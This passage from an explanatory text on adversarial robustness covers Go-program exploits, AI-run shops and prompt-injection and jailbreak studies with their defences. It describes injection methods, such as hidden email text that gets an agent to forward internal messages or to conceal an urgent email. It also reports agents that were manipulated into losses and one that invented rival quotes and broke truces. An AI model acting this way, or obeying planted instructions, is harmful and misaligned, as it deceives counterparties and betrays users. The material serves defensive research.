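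They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, network of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Known attack positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
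| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

After nine rounds, training had enabled KataGo to beat all the earlier attackers in the series. But the new attackers mostly changed the size or shape of the ring, or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on one did not reliably carry over to the next.

The 91% attacker made KataGo give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from capturing one back. This attack didn't need a ring. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

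The defences did make attacks harder, at least when KataGo searched more. The separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the computation that went into KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original cyclic attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. A claim that KataGo resists attack is therefore incomplete without both the attacker's computation limit and the amount KataGo uses.

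The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never need to learn how to judge these positions. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so generating attacks with less computation would help the defender.

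### What playing strength measures

A Go player's rating summarizes results against the opponents who turned up. Worst-case strength depends instead on the best possible opponent for beating that player. Game theorists call the difference exploitability. If two players choose colours at random and draws are impossible, we can write it as

e(π) = max_σ W(σ, π) − ½,

where W(σ, π) is the probability that a player using strategy σ beats one using strategy π. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because nobody can beat it more than half the time. The maximum is 0.5. A single attacker gives a lower bound, since a better one may exist. With balanced colours, a win rate of 97.3% puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.473 or more.

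KataGo still beats human professionals in ordinary games, so its losses to adversarial opponents don't refute the claim that it plays better than humans. They show that even a player this strong can be easy to exploit, because a high rating doesn't limit how badly a player can do against an opponent that targets its weaknesses.

That inference had some support. Idealized self-play provably converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Other researchers had argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players of games like Go improve. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. But real self-play stops long before it covers all of Go, and the proof puts no limit on how large the remaining weaknesses can be.

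KataGo's weakness was surprising because it was severe and the exploit was easy to copy, yet it had apparently gone unused for years while many enthusiasts and professionals played against the program. Their games were a large sample of ordinary play, but none of these players had trained specifically to exploit KataGo.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a shopkeeper has to handle requests of almost any kind, and customers can win concessions simply by arguing. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Employees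 of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shop.

Claudius lost money, in part through mistakes that nobody provoked. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to remember the request. For a time it asked customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. It kept selling cola for $3 even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same cola for free. It also claimed for a while to be a person in a blue blazer, and Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

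Claudius also lost money because customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and many other people then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices reduced. It gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although almost all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It did resist some pressure, refusing orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

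The steepest fall in the shop's value doesn't fit neatly into either group. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others followed. Claudius then bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. Anthropic first attributed this pricing to a failure to research costs, but later wrote that mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into the losses. Both explanations may be right, because the demand began as a joke among staff, but they didn't need to deceive Claudius into underpricing the cubes when it never checked its costs.

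Anthropic's later account, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

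A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, served as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this explains why they shared many blind spots. Like the correlated errors among language models, shared blind spots make a second agent less useful as a check on the first.

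Customers could still mislead Claudius in the improved shop. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the organizers had to step in. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

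On another occasion, both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions months in advance, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They accepted this correction as readily as Claudius had accepted the invented votes. Making the agents less trusting would have made them harder to deceive but also harder to correct, so they needed a way to check what people told them.

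### Ordinary losses and manipulated ones

Neither account of the office shop breaks its losses down by cause, so we can't calculate how much the argumentative customers cost. We also can't attribute the second phase's better results to any one change, because Anthropic altered the models, tools, instructions and staffing while the shop was running. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the pressure on Claudius changed too. The record doesn't include how often people tried to manipulate it, so we can't calculate a success rate.

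Reporters at the Wall Street Journal put the set-ups from both phases through a harsher test in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the business began with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters systematically manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

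In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco as a separate project. An agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired two people and chose what to sell. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but got an employee to come in at the last minute. Luna also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

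Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, which is half of that amount. When a visitor came in September, the shop had no customers and was still losing money. The founders had never expected it to be lucrative.

Luna's reported mistakes were ordinary, but it had lost about 13% of its $100,000 budget, much more in dollars than the newsroom business could have lost with its $1,000. The newsroom business lost all of its money, a larger share than Luna did. Even as shares, the losses are hard to compare because the models, businesses and periods differed.

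An unnecessary candle order costs only the price of the candles, but a customer who finds an argument that works can repeat it or share it, as people did with the discounts, until the agent changes its behaviour or the stock runs out. The more people who might learn the argument, the less useful an average week's losses are for estimating the possible damage.

### Shops in simulation

Andon Labs had tested shopkeeping agents in simulation before Claudius started work. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for a vending machine, and orders stock by e-mail.

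The customers and suppliers exist only inside the program.

A formula simulates the customers. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts expected sales by about 20%. The formula then adjusts for the day, month, weather and variety of goods, and adds random noise. These customers can buy less if the price is too high, but they can't ask for a discount, claim to be the chief executive or tell each other about a trick that worked.

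When the agent e-mails a real wholesaler's address, a language model writes the supplier's reply using the agent's request and public information about the company. If the agent orders properly, the goods arrive a few days later. The set-up does not reward these suppliers for cheating the agent or hiding instructions in their replies, and they do not train against the agent.

Agents also failed when they had no opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, the agent believed an order had arrived before it had, and could not restock the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. Random noise in sales did not visibly contribute to this failure. One early mistake led to the next, so the disturbances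 were correlated in time even though nobody had selected them.

A high score on this benchmark is evidence that an agent can manage stock and money over many days, but not that it can handle customers who argue. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that adds adversarial suppliers and runs for a simulated year.

Newer models do not always handle such suppliers better. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat rival models from OpenAI and Google on the new version. But according to a social-media post listed on Backlist, Claude Opus 4.8 later did worse than Opus 4.7, partly because it was weak against adversarial agents.

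In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete with each other, an agent can itself become the source of structured disturbances. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes in negotiations with suppliers, broke 11 truces with competitors, and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Claudius, by contrast, had lost money by believing customers and giving in to them. Profit alone doesn't show whether an agent resists manipulation or manipulates others, so a test of robustness in business also needs a criterion for honest dealing.

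### Programs that evolve against each other

The shop's customers learned from its responses, but nobody controlled what they tried. Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows a more controlled experiment. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells. They take turns executing one instruction each, and any program can overwrite any cell. A warrior wins by being the last one running, and it crashes an opponent by getting it to execute an invalid instruction.

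*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. A selection program kept the best warrior of each behavioural type so that the search did not settle too early on one approach. The score rewarded both surviving and eliminating others. A duel awards two points at a steady rate, split equally while both warriors are alive and given entirely to the survivor after one dies. A warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through therefore scores 1.5 to the opponent's 0.5.

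In the experiment with fixed opponents, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of them, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 on average. The battles began with the warriors at random places in memory, but this random variation did little to prepare the evolved warriors for opponents with other strategies.

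In the second experiment, each round produced a new champion, which joined the set of opponents for the next round. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human warriors that had played no part in their evolution. The share of these human warriors that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, and one of the better champions reached 84.5%.

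Champions became more general even when each new one faced only its immediate predecessor. A larger set of past opponents had a clearer effect on cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The number of these cycles fell by 77% when the search used up to ten previous champions instead of one.

Some of the rise in generality may come from longer search, because each round starts with all the earlier champions and improves on them. A fair control would run the same number of rounds against one fixed opponent. The comparison between short and long memories is less affected by this problem, since both kinds of run go through successive rounds.

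Success against unseen human warriors is still a survival rate over ordinary opponents, like KataGo's results against people, because those warriors were not written to beat the evolved champions. The counterpart to the new attackers in Go would be a fresh search against the final champion alone, and the experiment with fixed opponents suggests that such a search might succeed. For 89.1% of the human warriors, at least one warrior in the evolved set won outright, although the typical evolved warrior was a poor all-round player.

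## Language-model agents under tool failures, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Most agents built on language models receive both instructions and other information as text, and have to work out from that text what to act on. Claudius, the office shopkeeper, received its owner's instructions, its stock records and its customers' claims this way.

### One stream of text

A language model takes a text and continues it. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, read files, run code or send e-mail. The agent then alternates between reasoning and acting. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an inbox:

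1. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools.
2. It writes some reasoning and a tool call, here a request to open the inbox.
3. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the e-mails to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes either another tool call or the final summary.

Everything the agent finds out about the world therefore reaches the model in the same stream as its instructions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model, describes an example of the resulting attack, called prompt injection. An attacker sends an e-mail with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages, and an agent asked only to summarize the inbox may forward them. The attacker chooses this disturbance and can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes, so it is also correlated across copies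 of the agent.

Labels in the text mark which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool. They influence the model but don't enforce a restriction the way a locked file does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an experiment that put an identically worded false claim under different labels. In mathematics and logic tasks, models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it no longer appeared as their own reasoning.

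Krakovna and Kumar suspected a conflict between robustness and retargetability. It seems to apply to language-model agents, because a single sentence can give an agent a new task and strangers can write such sentences. This is an inference from patterns in the Game of Life, and the conflict need not be absolute. Training can teach a model to treat a sentence from its user differently from the same sentence in an e-mail, but this works only partly in the tests below.

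### Tools that fail

*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) comes closest to random local noise. It rejects each tool call with a fixed probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, as if the network had timed out. Even the 10% rate noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty.

At that rate, a task with 20 tool calls has an 88% chance of at least one rejection. But a rejected call will probably work the next time. If an agent tries each call up to four times, all four attempts fail for only one call in 10,000, and the chance of this happening to any of the 20 calls is 0.2%. Unless the number of steps was tightly limited, the drop in performance suggests that agents often fail to recover from a fault that a retry would fix.

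Retrying doesn't help if a tool is permanently broken. Suppose one tool in ten is broken this way, and a task needs five different tools. A randomly chosen call still fails 10% of the time, but now there is a 41% chance that the agent can't complete the task as planned, however often it tries. As with McCann's faulty cells, the failure rate of a single call doesn't show which kind of fault is present. The Loud/Quiet benchmark, which *Same Error, Different Recovery* summarizes, mixed timeouts with missing tools, changed formats and silently corrupted results. In up to 22.2% of trials, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row, though some of those calls may have been sensible retries.

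Silent faults are harder to handle because no error message prompts a retry. *PALADIN* (2025) reports that when a tool fails silently, agents often get stuck or claim a success that never happened, and that training on examples of recovery helps models of different sizes. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that letting a model reflect on a failure and reason for additional rounds improved results without further training.

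*Beyond Function Calling* injects only failures from which an agent can recover. This makes the score easier to interpret, since any failed task is the agent's fault. But it also leaves out cases in which the agent should stop and tell the user that the task can't be done. An agent could do well on such a benchmark and still invent a result when a tool is permanently unavailable.

*When Tools Fail* (2026) adds that an early error can spread through later tool calls. A wrong customer number in the second step, for example, can make every later lookup return correct information about the wrong person. Faults that occur independently may therefore produce strongly correlated errors.

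### Noise tuned to do harm

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared disturbances from users with those from tools. Its user noise consists of vague, contradictory or rambling requests, changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of what the agent knows. Its tool noise includes failed calls, missing data, wrong facts and misleading content. The table gives the success rates of four models on τ²-Bench, a set of service tasks with a simulated customer. All four reasoned before answering.

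| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 55% | 37% |

Tool noise reduced the success rate of every model in the study on these tasks by between 19% and 47% of its normal level, a larger drop than user noise caused. On a second set of service tasks, VitaBench, the two kinds of noise did similar harm to most models.

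These disturbances were partly selected for their effect, although the study calls them noise. The kinds of noise came from records of real use, but a language model wrote the particular examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues tuned that model's prompt to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while keeping each task solvable, then froze the prompt and used it for all the models tested.

The paper gives o3 as its example of a reference agent, but o3 lost only 13 percentage points to tool noise, the smallest loss of any model. So the tuning did not produce noise that was especially bad for o3. The main results include no untuned noise of the same kinds, so we can't tell how much the tuning added to the losses. The scores are best read as survival rates under difficult but non-adaptive conditions, somewhere between random faults and an attack.

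### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800. The 44 scenarios gave agents rules to follow and simulated tools, and participants succeeded by getting an agent to break a rule, for example by revealing private data. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart helped judge the attempts.

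The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. Although the models resisted most attempts, every model broke the rules at least once in every scenario.

Participants succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, each of which could include several attempts. The success rate was 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they planted instructions in material the agent would read. Planted instructions had the higher success rate in every category that allowed both approaches. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorized purchases, where the rates were 4.2% for direct attempts and 36.8% for planted instructions.

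Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. With one query per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models broke them in nearly 100%. These rates are so high because the attacks had already worked on some model, so they don't measure how often a newcomer's own attacks would succeed. But they show that an attacker who can reuse other people's successful attacks has little to invent. Attacks transferred particularly well between models from the same developer.

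*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which participants could attack only through planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. In one, participants had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent email mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

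For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants evidently weren't running out of attacks, and their success rate didn't improve much with practice. But they moved freely between scenarios, so this trend doesn't give the probability that an attack on a particular agent succeeds after a certain number of attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. The figures are a lower bound in another respect, since someone with more skill or time could do better than the average participant. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the totals.

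The rates from the two competitions don't show whether agents became safer between them. The models, scenarios and success criteria all changed, and the 27.1% is a share of sessions, while the later figures are shares of attempts.

### Noise and attack on the same model

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both the noise tests and the 2026 competition. Tool noise lowered its task success rate from 60% to 37%, and attackers in the competition succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts against it. These figures don't show which is the greater danger, because the first result is a drop in completed tasks and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded.

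Any error counts as a failure in the noise test, but an attack in the competition succeeds only if the agent takes one specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceals it. Wrong facts from a tool might spoil an e-mail summary in many ways, few of which would hide the one message an attacker wants hidden. A control for the competition would replace the attack with harmless text of the same length and measure how often the agent still took the target action. The competition's published results include no such control, though the rate would presumably be very low.

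The attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 15 attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one success. The true figure for a given agent may be much higher or lower, because some scenarios are easier than others. Random tool faults become more frequent with use, but they don't accumulate towards a particular result.

Both studies found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its robustness. In the noise test, GPT-5.2 succeeded more often than o3 when there was no noise, but its success rate fell more when tools were faulty. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable but easy to attack.

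### Typing errors as a defence

Random noise can also protect a model. In a jailbreak, an attacker, often the user, tries to get a language model to give help that its safety training is meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks contain strings of characters, found by computer search, that mean nothing to a human reader. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that these prompts tend to stop working when a few characters change.

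SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt and randomly alters characters in each copy. The model answers all of them, and the user gets an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply with the request or refuse it. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions inserting and swapping characters as possible alterations. The idea comes from the smoothing method for images, and both methods benefit from drawing the noise after the attacker has settled on an input.

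A simplified example shows when the vote helps. Suppose a jailbreak depends on 40 characters, and each character in a copy has an independent 5% chance of changing. On average, two of the 40 change. The table shows how often the attack fails in one copy, in most of 3 copies, and in most of 11 copies.

| The attack breaks if at least | One copy | Most of 3 copies | Most of 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
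| 1 character changes | 87% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2 characters change | 60% | 65% | 76% |
| 3 characters change | 32% | 25% | 11% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single altered copy even more likely. Voting over 11 copies is an almost complete defence against the most fragile attack. But if the attack still works after two characters are changed, the model would be safer with one altered copy than with 11. Altering more characters would break this attack too, but it would also make ordinary prompts harder for the model to interpret.

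The guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that an attack fails once a certain small number of its characters change, so the defender would have to know how fragile an attack is before anyone has used it. The smoothing guarantee for images doesn't need this assumption because it follows from the measured votes, whatever the network or the attacker does.

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM achieved the best results of the time against four automated jailbreak methods: GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG. It also withstood a version of GCG adapted to it, with a small but noticeable loss of ordinary performance. PAIR writes readable prompts, so the defence has some value against attacks that don't use meaningless strings. But a model that can understand a harmless question with several typing errors can usually understand a harmful one too, and the assumption behind SmoothLLM's guarantee fails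 for such prompts.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) perturbs prompts with paraphrases instead of typing errors. In its tests on three models and three kinds of jailbreak, this gave the best balance of protection and ordinary performance among the defences compared. It suits attacks that depend on a particular phrasing, but an injected instruction to forward some messages is harmful because of its meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves.

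### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against someone who studies it, as KataGo's developers found with the cyclic attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. According to Dziemian and colleagues, these attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%.

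The study also included a human competition on ten models and five defences, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The automated tests required only the attacker's task to be completed, so comparing the two success rates directly would make human attackers look weaker than they were.

Newer models show the same pattern with jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks built from fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

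Anthropic's September 2026 card allows the closest comparison of known and adaptive attacks because the same models faced both. The fixed benchmark comes from Gray Swan, the company that ran the two public competitions, and contains 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then tested it on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. A newer version of Shade received longer training on more varied attacks. The table gives attack success rates when the models reason before answering.

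| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Older Shade, per attempt | Newer Shade, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Against Fable 5.1, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first attempt across coding and other tasks, and 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts on coding alone. A trained attacker with a single attempt succeeded far more often than either rate.

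A better attacker can also change how models rank. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade, but was much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the newer one. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore poor evidence about how the next will do, even with the same scenarios and number of attempts. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive to attackers, since a real attacker can't practise on the exact task and might be caught after repeated attempts.

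### Which model answered

Fable 5.1's figures describe the model together with its safety classifiers, which are separate models that look for dangerous requests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which the classifiers hand certain requests. In the test with the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from its answers rather than from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

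The result shows that two safety measures can work against each other. A classifier meant to stop people from getting help with hacking sent the agent's coding tasks to a model that was easier to hijack. Testing Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, or the classifiers without an agent, would have missed this. The result doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 is immune on its own, because the classifier decided which requests it saw and may have sent the more dangerous ones to the other model.

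### One attempt and many

Developers increasingly publish attack success rates for a stated number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that controlled a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

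If each attempt on the screen-controlling agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure was well below 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Results from the older Shade attacker show this even more clearly. With an extra defence in place, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt had that same independent chance, it would have succeeded within 200 attempts in about 98% of scenarios, but it did so in only 18 of the 40. An average success rate per attempt can therefore overstate the danger in most scenarios and hide a few where attacks succeed easily.

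OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections withstood per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attacker's success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 queries would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure. Attackers adjust their approach as they converse with the model, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts allowed. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that were not used in its training.

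Fixed benchmarks also go out of date, because each covers only one collection of attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in July 2026, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The rate was 16.5% for the best model from another developer and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Gray Swan had updated the benchmark, Anthropic could report on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Part of the rise may come from a change in procedure that let classifiers hand requests to older models.

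### Layers of classifiers

Training a model to refuse doesn't stop every attack, so developers add separate safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks what users write and one that checks the model's answer as it is generated. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so developers can generate new training data when the rules or the threats change.

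*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a later system that evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless in isolation. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Simple probes, which read the model's internal values, add another signal. Together these changes cut computation to a fortieth of what a single classifier would need to check every exchange in context, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

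In over 1,700 hours of attacks by testers, no jailbreak got the new system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for everything. It does not rule out smaller failures, because an attack that got full answers to only some of the eight questions would not have counted as a universal jailbreak.

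A similar claim was tested outside the laboratory in mid-2026. In June, Anthropic judged that the cybersecurity safeguards on its new models were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A jailbreak then led the US government to impose export controls on the models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Like the first repair to KataGo, the classifier addresses a known attack, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how hard it is to find another.

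Stricter classifiers also block legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the earlier blocks were not needed for security, and a low block rate does not by itself indicate weak protection.

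Anthropic defends against prompt injection with probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For coding agents, the probes reduced the newer Shade attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes. The probes made attacks slower and more conspicuous, but made few scenarios safe from a persistent attacker.

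Another classifier can check the agent's actions before they take effect. It adds little if it misses the same attacks as the probes, just as a backup model adds little if it shares the first model's mistakes.

None of 1,100 attempts in 110 browser scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 with both layers on, compared with 29 with both off. Testers had developed these attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of how well the layers would stop an injection designed to get past both at once. The Decoder reported a similar result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

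Some layers of defense limit how many attempts an attacker can make, rather than the chance that each one succeeds. OpenAI combines trained refusals and classifiers with later analysis of how people have used its models, and treats higher-risk accounts more strictly. Suppose an attack has a 0.2% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned. An attacker who could keep trying forever would eventually succeed, but bans reduce the chance of ever succeeding to about 17%. This assumes that a ban is final, but someone who can open new accounts can start again after each ban.
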